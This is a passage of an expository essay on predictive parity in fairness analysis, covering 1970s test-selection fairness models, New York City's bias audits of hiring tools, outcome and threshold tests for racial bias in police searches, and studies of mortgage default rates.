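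The drawback is that the same decision can have different consequences for different groups. In one of their examples, the cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in group X and on 1 in group Y. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.75 and the false positive rate is 0.25. If the stakes are 2 for everyone, 84% of group X and 50% of group Y comply, and PPV is 94% in X and 75% in Y. The institution must double the stakes for Y alone to raise its compliance to 84%.

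Penn and Patty show that unequal stakes are unavoidable whenever one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution, a common way to model disadvantage. If the two groups' cost distributions cross, equal stakes can be enough, though sometimes only by discouraging compliance.

Penn and Patty's model suits tax or benefit rules better than it suits COMPAS. It excludes cases where the behaviour is already fixed, such as a criminal record. A COMPAS score comes before the two years it predicts, so nothing a defendant does in that time can change it. To use their method, a court would also have to attach different penalties to the same label according to race.

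## Tests for jobs and college places: the equal probability model

The COMPAS dispute repeated an argument psychologists had already had about tests for jobs and college places. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by most employers and by universities that took federal money, so institutions that selected people by test score had to ask whether their tests were fair, above all to Black applicants. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) reviews the answers researchers gave between 1966 and 1976. One of them, the equal probability model of 1973, is the same criterion as predictive parity.

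### The rival models

A college or employer gives applicants a test and selects those who score above a cut-off. Each person selected later succeeds or fails, where success might mean reaching a pass mark in college grades or job performance. The test is imperfect, so some of the people rejected would have succeeded. If one group scores lower on average than another, the institution has to decide where to set the cut-off and whether to use the same one for both.

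In T. Anne Cleary's regression model (1968), a test is biased for a group if a regression line fitted to everyone consistently predicts results for that group that are too low or too high. The line gives the average later result for each test score. The remedy is to use a separate line for each group and admit the people with the highest predictions. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little sign of bias. Later work mostly found errors in favour of minority students. Camilli (2006), in *Test fairness*, cites a review of 49 studies in which admission tests overpredicted the first-year grades of most African American and Hispanic students by about 0.11 on a four-point scale.

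Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass (1971) proposed what later writers call the equal risk model. It sets each group's cut-off so that applicants who score exactly at the cut-off have the same chance of success in every group. Cole, in *Bias in Selection*, calls this the employer's model, because the employer chooses the risk. Cole also points out that the model perversely penalizes applicants when the institution's test predicts poorly for their group. If the employer wants at least a 70% chance of success, an applicant's predicted result must be about half a standard error above the pass mark. The standard error is larger for a group whose results the test predicts poorly, so its members need higher predictions to get in.

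Robert Thorndike's constant ratio model (1971) requires each group's selection rate to be proportional to its success rate. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, their selection rates must be in the ratio 50 to 80. Cole's conditional probability model gives people who would succeed the same chance of selection whatever their group. In machine learning this is called "equality of opportunity".

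Linn (1973), in *Fair Test Use in Selection*, added the equal probability model, which requires the share of selected people who succeed to be the same in every group. This is predictive parity. It averages over everyone above the cut-off, while equal risk applies only to people at the cut-off. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Linn introduced the criterion without advocating it.

Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that some of these ideas conflict, decades before the theorems about risk scores. He wrote them as conditions on the correlation between group membership and test score. Suppose success has a correlation of 0.2 with group membership and 0.5 with test score. Cleary's model then requires a correlation of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 between group and test score, and Thorndike's requires 0.2. A third condition, which Cole's model also meets, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The three conditions agree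 only if the test predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group.

### One hundred places

In one of Cole's examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. Minority applicants score one standard deviation lower on average, but a given score predicts the same later performance in both groups, so Cleary would find no bias. About 31% of minority and 50% of majority applicants would succeed if admitted. The table gives the shares that each model admits. Cole left out Linn's model, but its shares and the success rates can be calculated from the same assumptions (normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.5 between score and performance).

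| Model | Minority admitted | Majority admitted | Ratio of the two | Minority success rate (PPV) | Majority success rate (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary; Einhorn and Bass | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.19 | 74% | 76% |
| Thorndike | 13.3% | 21.6% | 0.62 | 63% | 77% |
| Cole | 16.4% | 20.9% | 0.78 | 61% | 78% |
| Linn | 3.0% | 24.2% | 0.13 | 76% | 76% |
| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% | 1.00 | 59% | 78% |

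Under Linn's model, the institution admits the fewest minority applicants, three out of a hundred. As with the orange and blue borrowers, a common cut-off gives the majority, which has more high scorers, a slightly higher PPV. To close that gap, the institution has to raise the minority cut-off, so it turns away minority applicants with the same scores and prospects as majority applicants it admits.

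A National Research Council committee later classed Linn's model as one of the "performance fair" methods, which take account of how many people would succeed, and contrasted them with "test fair" methods such as Cleary's. In this example, Linn's model does less for the low-scoring group than Cleary's does, although the label suggests it would do more.

### The converse argument

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick published their objection in 1976, in a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* on selection. Each model sets a condition for people who are selected or who would succeed. The same condition can be set for people who are rejected or who would fail, and the logic of the models gives no reason to prefer either version. If a model is coherent, both versions should lead to the same cut-offs.

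| Model | What must be equal across groups | The converse |
|---|---|---|
| Equal risk | Chance of success at the cut-off | Chance of failure at the cut-off |
| Constant ratio | Number selected ÷ number who would succeed | Number rejected ÷ number who would fail |
| Conditional probability | Share selected, among those who would succeed | Share rejected, among those who would fail |
| Equal probability | Share who succeed, among those selected (PPV) | Share who would fail, among those rejected (NPV) |

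The equal risk model gives the same cut-off score whether it is stated in terms of success or failure, because a 60% chance of success is a 40% chance of failure. Camilli reports that the other three models generally give different cut-offs for the two versions.

Linn's model fails in a small example. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B take a test with scores from 1 to 5, and people with the same score have the same chance of success in both groups.

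| Score | Chance of success | Applicants in A | Applicants in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20 | 35 |
| 2 | 40% | 20 | 35 |
| 3 | 60% | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 80% | 20 | 10 |
| 5 | 100% | 20 | 0 |

The institution admits everyone in group A who scores 3 or more. Of these 60 people, 48 succeed, a PPV of 80%. Of the 40 it rejects, 28 would have failed, an NPV of 70%. The institution then has to choose a cut-off for group B.

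| Cut-off in B | Admitted | Succeed | PPV | Rejected | Would have failed | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 67% | 70 | 49 | 70% |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 90 | 57 | 63% |

Equal PPV requires a cut-off of 4 and equal NPV requires a cut-off of 3, so whether the 20 people in group B who scored 3 get in depends on which measure is equalized. Someone who wants admissions to be equally reliable would reject them, while someone who wants rejections to be equally reliable would admit them. Both would call their choice equal treatment of the groups.

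Thorndike's model has the same problem. Let b be a group's base rate, and suppose the selection rate is k × b and the rejection rate is m × (1 − b), with the same k and m in every group. The two rates sum to 1, so k × b + m × (1 − b) = 1 for every group. When base rates differ, the only solution is k = m = 1, so the institution can avoid the problem only by selecting exactly as many people from each group as would succeed, and it rarely has that many places.

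One response is to require both versions at once, which for Linn's model means equal PPV and equal NPV, or conditional use accuracy equality. Petersen and Novick considered such pairs and rejected them because they would hold only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found a flaw in this reasoning. Petersen and Novick claimed, for example, that equalizing both of Cole's rates across groups requires equal base rates. But a test that admits 80% of would-be successes and 30% of would-be failures in each group equalizes both rates, whatever the base rates. The bank in the loan example also had equal PPV and equal NPV across groups despite different base rates.

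Still, the double standard fixes every group's selection rate, as the earlier derivation showed, so the number selected cannot be adjusted to match the number of places. In Cole's example, even equal NPV alone is impossible. Of all the minority applicants, 69% would fail, so at least 69% of those rejected would have failed, however the 100 places are divided. At least 300 of the 400 majority applicants must also be rejected, and at most 59% of those would have failed.

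The converse argument therefore shows that equality between groups is not enough to justify predictive parity, since one could just as well demand equality for the people rejected. It doesn't show that predictive parity by itself is impossible or incoherent. A defender needs a separate reason to focus on the people selected. One practical reason, already noted, is that lenders see outcomes only for the people they select. This is a weak moral reason in hiring and admissions, where selection is the benefit and rejected applicants who would have succeeded bear the loss.

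That loss can be large. Camilli quotes a study by Linda Wightman of minority law students whom schools would have rejected if they had looked only at numerical credentials. Between 72% and 88% of them passed the bar exam. Schools had admitted these students partly for other strengths, so the pass rate for everyone below a cut-off based on those credentials would probably be lower. If schools had used such a cut-off, an audit of PPV would have left out all of these students, because PPV counts only people who are admitted.

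### Explicit utilities, and the replies

Petersen and Novick wanted to replace the fairness models with decision theory. The institution assigns a utility, a number for how good or bad the result is, to each of four outcomes: admitting someone who succeeds, admitting someone who fails, rejecting someone who would have succeeded and rejecting someone who would have failed. It then picks the cut-offs with the highest expected total utility. Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, developed the mathematics for selection with and without a limit on places.

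With no limit on places, the institution can compare the expected loss from admitting each applicant with the expected loss from rejecting them. Suppose admitting someone who fails is a loss of 3 units and rejecting someone who would have succeeded is a loss of 2. For a person with success chance p, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − p) from admission and 2 × p from rejection. Admission is at least as good when p is 0.6 or more, which is a score of 3 in the example above. If the institution believes that missing a good applicant from group B is worse, say a loss of 4.5, the threshold for group B falls to 3/7.5 = 0.4, and a score of 2 is enough. The converse problem disappears because the calculation counts successes and failures among both the admitted and the rejected. The institution also states any preference for a group openly, as a number that people can dispute.

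Camilli considers it desirable to base selection on explicit utilities, but hard in practice because there may be no consensus on what the utilities are. Linn argued in 1976 that the selection models contained hidden values, which researchers should deal with explicitly. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt tied the models to ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. Arthur Jensen argued in 1980 that every approach except choosing individuals by their predicted performance amounts to a quota, and that only individual selection maximises utility. Camilli answers that this assumes one agreed definition of utility.

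Jensen's argument also depends on the test predicting performance well. The committee behind the "performance fair" label studied the General Aptitude Test Battery, a widely used employment test, and found an average correlation with job performance of 0.12 for Black employees and 0.19 for non-minority employees. With correlations this low, someone who scores lower will quite often do the job better than someone who scores higher.

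Research on mathematical definitions of test fairness more or less stopped after 1976. Cole wrote in 2001 that the research had produced no clear procedure for deciding whether a test was fair.

### What hiring rules measure now

US employment law instead starts from selection rates. Under the federal "four-fifths rule", a group's selection rate signals adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Camilli explains that a practice with adverse impact is unlawful only if the employer cannot show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, or if the employer refuses an alternative with less impact.

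New York City applies the same arithmetic to hiring software. Its Local Law 144 of 2021, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes as a first in the nation, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor computes the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides it by the rate of the most selected category to get the "impact ratio". If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the overall median instead of the selection rate. The employer must publish the results, but the rule sets no pass mark.

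In the city's own illustration, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, for an impact ratio of 0.979. The lowest ratio in the table is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom the tool selects 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. (The rule lets auditors leave categories that make up less than 2% of the data out of the ratios.)

The required calculations use no information about how people performed after they were hired, so an audit that does only what the rule requires cannot show whether a tool has predictive parity. The city does not ask employers to report PPV, and a tool with equal PPV may have a low impact ratio. In Cole's example, the selection with equal PPV has an impact ratio of 0.13, and the selection with an impact ratio of 1 has success rates of 59% and 78%.

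Equal PPV could matter more if a case reached the question of job-relatedness, but it would be weak evidence even then. If the same share of two groups would succeed in the job, a tool that picks people at random has equal PPV in both. The employer needs to show that the people selected do better than the applicants as a whole would have done, and equal PPV is not evidence of this. An employer also cannot legally set a separate cut-off for each race to make PPV equal. The US Employment Service began ranking test-takers within their own ethnic group in 1981, and Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this practice.

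DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the State Comptroller found New York City's enforcement of the law "ineffective". According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the problems included inadequate reviews of employers' bias audits, and the city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) was warning companies to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. Employers are therefore more likely than before to have to defend their impact ratios, and a separate PPV analysis would not excuse a missing or faulty audit.

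## Police searches: comparing how often contraband is found

New York City's hiring audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups, but don't measure how well those people do afterwards. Researchers who look for racial bias in police searches often compare how frequently searches of each group find contraband, rather than how frequently each group is searched.

During a traffic stop in the United States, an officer who suspects a more serious offence may search the driver or the car for contraband, such as drugs or illegal weapons. Here, being selected means being searched, which is a burden, and the outcome is 1 if the person has contraband. Researchers call the share of searches that find contraband the hit rate. If officers find all the contraband carried by the people they search, the hit rate is the positive predictive value (PPV) of the decision to search, and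 equal hit rates across races are predictive parity. The same calculation applies even though officers decide without an algorithm.

### Becker's outcome test

The simplest test for bias, which statisticians call a benchmark test, compares search rates between groups. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) covers 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina. Officers searched 5.4% of the Black drivers they stopped and 3.1% of the white drivers. This gap doesn't prove bias, because officers may have had good grounds for suspicion more often in one group. An analyst could adjust for those grounds, but stop records leave out much of what an officer sees, such as nervous behaviour.

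The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test in 1957 and returned to it in 1993. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) restates his reasoning that outsiders can't observe why officers search people but can observe what officers find. If officers require equally strong evidence against everyone, their searches of Black and white drivers should turn up contraband equally often. If their searches of Black drivers turn it up less often, they are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence.

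A lower PPV suggests bias against a group when selection is a burden, such as a police search. When selection is a benefit, such as a loan, a higher PPV suggests bias against the group, since lenders appear to accept only its safest applicants.

### The Maryland model

Becker's argument uses the success rate of the average search to infer how much evidence lay behind the weakest one. In *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (1999, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2001), Knowles, Persico and Todd built a model in which the average and weakest searches are equally likely to find contraband. They tested it on records of 1,590 searches on I-95 between 1995 and 1999, which the Maryland State Police had to keep after settling a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Black drivers made up 63% of the people searched but, according to a study the ACLU had commissioned,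 only 18% of motorists on the road.

In the model, an officer gains 1 from each conviction and loses t for each search, with t between 0 and 1. Searching a type of driver is worthwhile if the chance that this type carries drugs is above t. A prejudiced officer has a lower t for one race.

Drivers respond to the risk of a search. A driver who carries drugs gains u if nobody searches the car and loses j if an officer does. If officers search this type of driver with probability g, carrying drugs pays off when

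(1 − g) × u > g × j, or g < u/(u + j)

If more than a share t of some type of driver carried drugs, officers would search every driver of that type, so carrying would no longer be worthwhile and the share would fall. If the share were below t, officers would search none of them, and the share would rise. The only stable result is that exactly a share t of each type carries drugs, while officers search that type at the rate u/(u + j).

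For example, let the threshold t be 0.3 for everyone. Drivers in one group gain 1 if they carry drugs without being caught and lose 9 if caught, so officers search 10% of them. Drivers in another group gain 1 and lose 4, so officers search 20%. In both groups 30% of drivers carry drugs, so the hit rate is also 30%. Officers search the second group twice as often without any prejudice, which Knowles and colleagues call statistical discrimination. Everyone searched has the same risk, so the hit rate equals the threshold and the outcome test gives the right answer.

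Knowles and colleagues report that in the Maryland data, officers found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers they searched, 32% of the white drivers and 11% of the Hispanic drivers. Chance could easily explain the difference between Black and white drivers (p = 0.33). They concluded that the Black–white disparity in searches was consistent with unprejudiced police, while the Hispanic figure suggested prejudice. However, the Hispanic sample included only 97 searches, and when officers did find drugs on Hispanic drivers, the quantities tended to be large.

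The ACLU's lawyers had already drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly equal hit rates. Across Maryland, police found contraband in 28.4% of searches of Black drivers and 28.8% of searches of white drivers, so the lawyers argued that the "racial distortion" in searches was unnecessary. Under the model, equal hit rates might reflect unprejudiced police work, but that doesn't resolve the lawyers' complaint about the burden of searches. About two-thirds of the searches in each group found no drugs, and most of those searches were of Black drivers. Knowles and colleagues themselves call an outcome unfair if drivers who differ only in race have different chances of being searched.

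The model also needs strong assumptions. The criminologists Robin Engel and Rob Tillyer, cited by Simoiu and colleagues, object that it requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is. Dharmapala generalised the model in a paper also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, adding drivers whom the police never see and two levels of offence. In that version, the Maryland data are consistent both with prejudice against Black men and with no prejudice. Persico and Todd defended the original model with further evidence from Maryland in *Hit Rates Test for Racial Bias in Motor-Vehicle Searches* (2008).

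Under the model, the chance of finding contraband should be the same whatever prompts a search. In North Carolina, officers found contraband in 52% of searches they based on seeing suspected contraband, compared with 29% of all searches. Officers there were evidently searching people with very different chances of carrying contraband.

### The average search and the marginal search

When the people searched have different chances of carrying contraband, the hit rate is an average that can be well above the search threshold. Infra-marginality is the gap between the average success rate of the people selected and the chance of success for someone who only just met the threshold. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) describes the same problem in lending, where a group's repayment rate is an average over borrowers with different risks.

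In a hypothetical example from Simoiu and colleagues, white drivers come in two easily distinguishable types, one with a 1% chance of carrying contraband and the other with a 75% chance. Black drivers also come in two types, with chances of 1% and 50%. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. Searches of white drivers find contraband 75% of the time, and searches of Black drivers 50% of the time. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against Black drivers, even though the officers used the same threshold for everyone.

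Conversely, hit rates can be equal even when officers apply a double standard. Suppose group A has 100 drivers with a 40% chance of carrying contraband and 100 with a 25% chance, and officers search only the 100 at 40%. Group B has 100 drivers with a 60% chance and 100 with a 20% chance, and officers search all 200. On average, they find contraband on 40 of the 100 people they search in A and on 60 + 20 = 80 of the 200 in B. The hit rate is 40% in both groups, yet officers search people in B who have a 20% chance of carrying contraband and don't search people in A who have a 25% chance.

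Officers couldn't fix this by choosing a better common threshold, because none of them gives equal hit rates:

| Officers search everyone with a chance of at least | Hit rate in A | Hit rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32.5% | 40% |
| 25% | 32.5% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | no searches | 60% |

A police department could not meet predictive parity for these two groups without applying a double standard. A lender faced the same conflict with the orange and blue borrowers. The equal risk model of the 1970s avoids this conflict by comparing applicants exactly at the cut-off, but an analyst who uses it as a test has to know who is at the cut-off.

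Police records don't identify the marginal driver, the one an officer only just decided to search. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) names this as the main obstacle to tests of this kind. The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found a way around it for bail, where cases reach judges more or less at random. The same idea can be applied to police searches. Suppose two officers each stop 1,000 similar drivers. One searches 50 and finds contraband on 15, and the other searches 60 and finds it on 17. The officers' overall hit rates are 30% and 28%, but the ten additional searches produced only two hits, so the marginal hit rate is about 20%. An analyst would calculate this rate for each race and compare the results. The method assumes that the officers would rank drivers in the same order, and it requires records of who made each decision.

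Ordinary people's views on whether one threshold with unequal results is fair seem to depend on why the groups differ. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about models in an imaginary medical setting. Participants preferred equal outcomes when the models performed equally well for each group or when they had no information about performance. When performance differed, especially in ways that matched gaps in the training data, they judged models that preserved the difference to be fairer. The study is weak evidence of what drivers would accept, because it is small and concerns medicine, where being selected may not be a burden.

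### Estimating the threshold

Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which tries to estimate the threshold itself. They model each stop in three steps:

1. The officer sums up everything visible at the stop as a probability p that the driver has contraband. The analyst never sees p, but assumes that it comes from a bell-like or skewed curve (a beta distribution) with its own mean and spread for each race in each department.
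2. The officer searches if p is at least t, a threshold that can differ by race and department.
3. If the officer searches, the chance of finding contraband is p.

The share of the area under the curve that lies above t gives the search rate, and the average of p above t gives the hit rate. The analyst looks for curves and thresholds that reproduce the recorded search and hit rates.

A group's search rate and hit rate can't determine three unknowns (the mean and spread of its drivers' risk, and the threshold for searching them). Simoiu and colleagues show this with two imaginary groups. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and the hit rates are 39% and 44%. These figures fit a threshold of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which is discrimination against red drivers. If the risks of blue drivers are more spread out, the figures fit equally well with a threshold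 of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which is discrimination against blue drivers.

With four races and 100 departments, the analyst has 800 observed rates but 1,200 unknowns. The test reduces the unknowns to 606 by assuming that the mean and spread in a department combine one effect for the driver's race and one for the department. It also starts from loose prior guesses and uses data from other departments to help estimate the values for those with few searches.

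The table gives results for North Carolina and for state patrol stops across the country. The national figures come from *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017). The team collected records of more than 60 million stops in 20 states for what became the Stanford Open Policing Project.

| Data | Drivers | Search rate | Hit rate | Inferred threshold |
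|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Carolina, 100 departments | White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| | Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| | Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| | Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |
| Raleigh, North Carolina | White | 2% | 13% | 9% |
| | Black | 4% | 16% | 6% |
| State patrols, 2011–2015 | White | 2.0% | 28% | 20% |
| | Black | 3.5% | 28% | 16% |
| | Hispanic | 3.8% | 22% | 14% |

(The national search rates cover more states than the hit rates and thresholds.)

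The hit rates and the inferred thresholds agree for Hispanic drivers but often disagree for Black drivers. In Raleigh, searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggests bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggests bias against Black drivers, because it attributes their higher hit rate to a larger number of Black drivers with a high chance of carrying contraband. Stops of Black drivers in Raleigh were three times as likely to end in a search because the officer saw suspected contraband, which gives this explanation some independent support. In the state patrol data, Pierson and colleagues report equal hit rates for Black and white drivers but thresholds that are four percentage points apart. For Asian drivers in North Carolina, the lower hit rate suggests discrimination, but the thresholds are about the same as for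 white drivers.

The state patrol hit rates were no longer exactly equal in data from eight state patrols covering stops up to 2018. They were 32.0% for white drivers, 29.4% for Black drivers and 24.3% for Hispanic drivers. The inferred thresholds changed little, at 20.9%, 16.0% and 13.9%.

Simoiu and colleagues checked their results in several ways. The fitted model reproduced the search rates almost perfectly and the hit rates to within about three percentage points. It gave lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers in every year, at every time of day, and in every age group. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week or the season, the thresholds differed little, as expected.

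The direction of the gap is more certain than its size. When Simoiu and colleagues counted only searches with recorded probable cause, the inferred threshold rose from 15% to 40% for white drivers and from 7% to 8% for Black drivers. Some increase makes sense because probable cause is a stricter legal standard, but the model then counts drivers searched on other grounds as not searched. It seems unwise to read any of these thresholds as the actual probability at which an officer decides to search.

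A lower search threshold for one group may also have an innocent explanation. If officers suspect cocaine more often in one group and marijuana in another, they might reasonably search the first group on weaker evidence. North Carolina's records don't include what the officer suspected. Thresholds may also vary within a department, for example because a search takes less time in a heavily policed neighbourhood.

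Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, found a different weakness when they applied the threshold test to pedestrian stops in New York. Researchers sometimes compare stops in daylight with stops in darkness at the same time of day, since officers see race less easily in the dark. This comparison assumes that people on the street are equally likely to carry contraband in either light. When Yuan and Ye fitted the test separately to the two sets of stops, they got very different risk curves for the same race. They therefore keep each race's risk curve the same in daylight and darkness, and require its threshold in darkness to be no higher than in daylight.

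In their simulations, the revised test found more of the biased precincts than the original did, but it estimated the thresholds less accurately. They attribute the original's greater accuracy to overfitting. They generated the simulated data to satisfy both of their assumptions, which favours the revised test. The assumption about darkness is debatable, since officers who see less might just as well demand more evidence before they stop someone.

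### Combining search rates with hit rates

In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) returned to the observed search and hit rates instead of estimating thresholds. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group only if officers search its members more often and find contraband in a smaller share of those searches. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

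The test relies on the monotone likelihood ratio property, the same condition that Camp used for COMPAS scores. Under this condition, a given group's share of the drivers at each risk level only rises or only falls as the risk level rises. A common search threshold then gives the higher-risk group a search rate and a hit rate at least as high as the other group's, as with COMPAS.

Suppose now that officers search group B more often than group A and find contraband less often. Either group could be the one with the higher risk:

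- If B has the lower risk, a common threshold would mean fewer searches in B. Officers search B more, so they must be using a lower threshold for B.
- If B has the higher risk, a common threshold would give B a hit rate at least as high as A's. It is lower, so again the threshold for B must be lower.

The analyst doesn't need to know which case applies. The result also holds for officers who don't follow a strict threshold, as long as they respond to risk in a similar way across groups.

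The guarantee does not hold without this property. In the earlier example, suppose that 20% of Black drivers have a 50% chance of carrying contraband and 10% of white drivers have a 75% chance. With the common threshold of 10%, officers search 20% of Black drivers and 10% of white drivers, with hit rates of 50% and 75%, so the robust test would wrongly report discrimination. The property fails because every driver at the 50% level is Black and every driver at the 75% level is white, so the share of Black drivers rises and then falls as risk increases. The red and blue drivers can mislead the test in the same way. Gaebler and Goel say that the danger is greatest where officers can judge one group's risk much more easily than another's.

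They tested the property on data about loan applicants, law school applicants, defendants with COMPAS scores and people stopped by the police, and found that it held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with known thresholds on the same data. The robust test was almost always right when it indicated discrimination, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated that officers were biased against the group they had in fact favoured. The risk estimates in these checks use only recorded variables, so they may miss some of the variation in risk that an officer would see.

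Gaebler and Goel analyzed 2.8 million stops made by 56 Californian police agencies in 2022. The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and it was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which Gaebler and Goel consider implausible given other research on police stops.

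In the table above, the robust test agrees with the threshold test about Black and Hispanic drivers in North Carolina and Hispanic drivers stopped by state patrols. It is inconclusive for Asian drivers, Black drivers in Raleigh and Black drivers stopped by state patrols. In those cases the threshold test depends most on the assumed shape of the risk curves, so the robust test's weaker assumptions reduce its power. An inconclusive result does not rule out a double standard, because the more the groups' base rates differ, the larger a double standard must be for the test to detect it.

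A test of search decisions can't show whether officers were biased in deciding whom to stop. If officers stop many Black drivers with little reason and let most of them go without a search, the additional stops lower the search rate for Black drivers but don't change the hit rate. Treating Black drivers worse could therefore change the robust test's result from discrimination to inconclusive.

Decision-makers can also discriminate deliberately while applying a uniform threshold. Gaebler and Goel mention redlining, in which lenders ignored evidence that individual applicants would repay so they could refuse loans to racial minorities. A lender who ignores this information can still apply one threshold to the crude estimates of creditworthiness that remain.

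Researchers have begun to apply the robust test beyond searches and loans, with some loss of rigour. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, compares acceptance rates with how accepted papers fare later. It lists three departures from the original theorem. It adjusts acceptance rates for reviewers' scores, field, year and length, whereas the theorem concerns raw rates. The later outcomes only approximate the quality that editors were trying to judge. The study also applies the logic to rejected papers, which the theorem doesn't cover, so it draws no conclusion from them alone. The second departure is less of a problem for police searches, because a search either turns up contraband or it doesn't.

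## Loans: comparing repayment among approved applicants

In lending, predictive parity means that approved borrowers default equally often in every group. Economists have applied the outcome test to mortgages as well as to police searches. Because a loan is a benefit, a higher PPV for one group suggests discrimination against that group, whereas in searches a lower PPV does.

PPV, here the share of approved applicants who repay, matters to borrowers because people who default on a mortgage can lose their homes. It also determines the lender's average profit per loan. Suppose a lender earns $10,000 on each mortgage that a borrower repays and loses $50,000 on each default. It makes an average of $7,000 per loan with a PPV of 95% and $4,600 with a PPV of 91%. If two groups have equal PPV, the lender makes the same average profit per loan on both, provided that defaults cost the same in each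 group.

### Default rates as evidence about discrimination

In 1992, researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston studied about 2,800 mortgage applications in the Boston area. Yinger reports in *Why Default Rates Cannot Shed Light on Mortgage Discrimination* that they found lenders were about 60% more likely to turn down Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants with comparable credit characteristics. Gary Becker and several journalists objected that the researchers should have looked at defaults. If lenders were discriminating, Becker wrote, default rates on loans to Black and Hispanic borrowers "should be lower, not higher".

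The largest test of this idea came from Berkovec, Canner and colleagues (1996), in *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance*. They studied nearly 220,000 mortgages insured between 1987 and 1989 by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a US government agency that mostly serves riskier borrowers. More than 80% of the loans covered over 95% of the home's value. The researchers could see which loans had ended by early 1993 in foreclosure, or in the borrower handing over the home to avoid it.

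Among loans from 1987, 9.0% of Black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers had defaulted, so the PPVs were 91.0% and 95.7%. Berkovec and colleagues controlled for income, assets, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, neighbourhood and many other factors. These factors explained about half of the gap, leaving a difference of about two percentage points.

| Year of loan | Loans | Default rate, all borrowers | Odds of default for Black borrowers relative to similar white borrowers |
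|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 29,056 | 5.3% | 1.41 |
| 1988 | 79,304 | 4.4% | 1.40 |
| 1989 | 111,596 | 2.4% | 1.89 |

(The default rate falls mainly because the later loans had less time to go wrong before the data ended.)

The controls matter because Berkovec and colleagues accepted that average default rates can mislead, for the same reason that average hit rates can. Their test compares borrowers who look alike to the researcher. Suppose a lender has more information than the researcher, and knows that in each group a third of these similar applicants have a 70% chance of repaying, a third 80% and a third 90%. If it approves white applicants with a chance of at least 75% but requires 85% from Black applicants, the white borrowers will repay 85% of the time on average, and the Black borrowers 90%. With a double standard, Black borrowers should therefore default less often than white borrowers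 with similar records.

Berkovec and colleagues found the opposite, and concluded that their results did not support claims of widespread racial bias in mortgage lending.

### The critics' replies

*Cityscape*, which published the study, printed several critiques in the same issue. Galster (1996), in *Comparing Loan Performance Between Races as a Test for Discrimination*, illustrated the problem with raw averages. In this example, majority applicants need a creditworthiness score of 60 for a conventional loan and 20 for an FHA loan, while a prejudiced lender requires 65 and 25 from minority applicants. A minority applicant with a score of 61 therefore gets an FHA loan instead of a conventional one, and one with a score of 22 gets no loan.

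| Average score of borrowers | Minority, same standard | Minority, higher standard | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHA loans | 32 | 45 | 47 |
| Conventional loans | 71 | 76 | 84 |

Discrimination raises the average minority borrower's score in both pools, but not above the majority average. Quigley (1996), in *Mortgage Performance and Housing Market Discrimination*, concluded more generally that a higher default rate among Black borrowers is consistent with lenders holding them to the same standard, a stricter one or a looser one.

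Controlling for borrowers' characteristics solves this only under two further assumptions. The first is that anything the lender knows and the researcher doesn't is unrelated to race. For example, the FHA data contained no credit histories. Berkovec and colleagues estimated that this omission inflated the effect of race by up to 40%, which was not enough to reverse the result.

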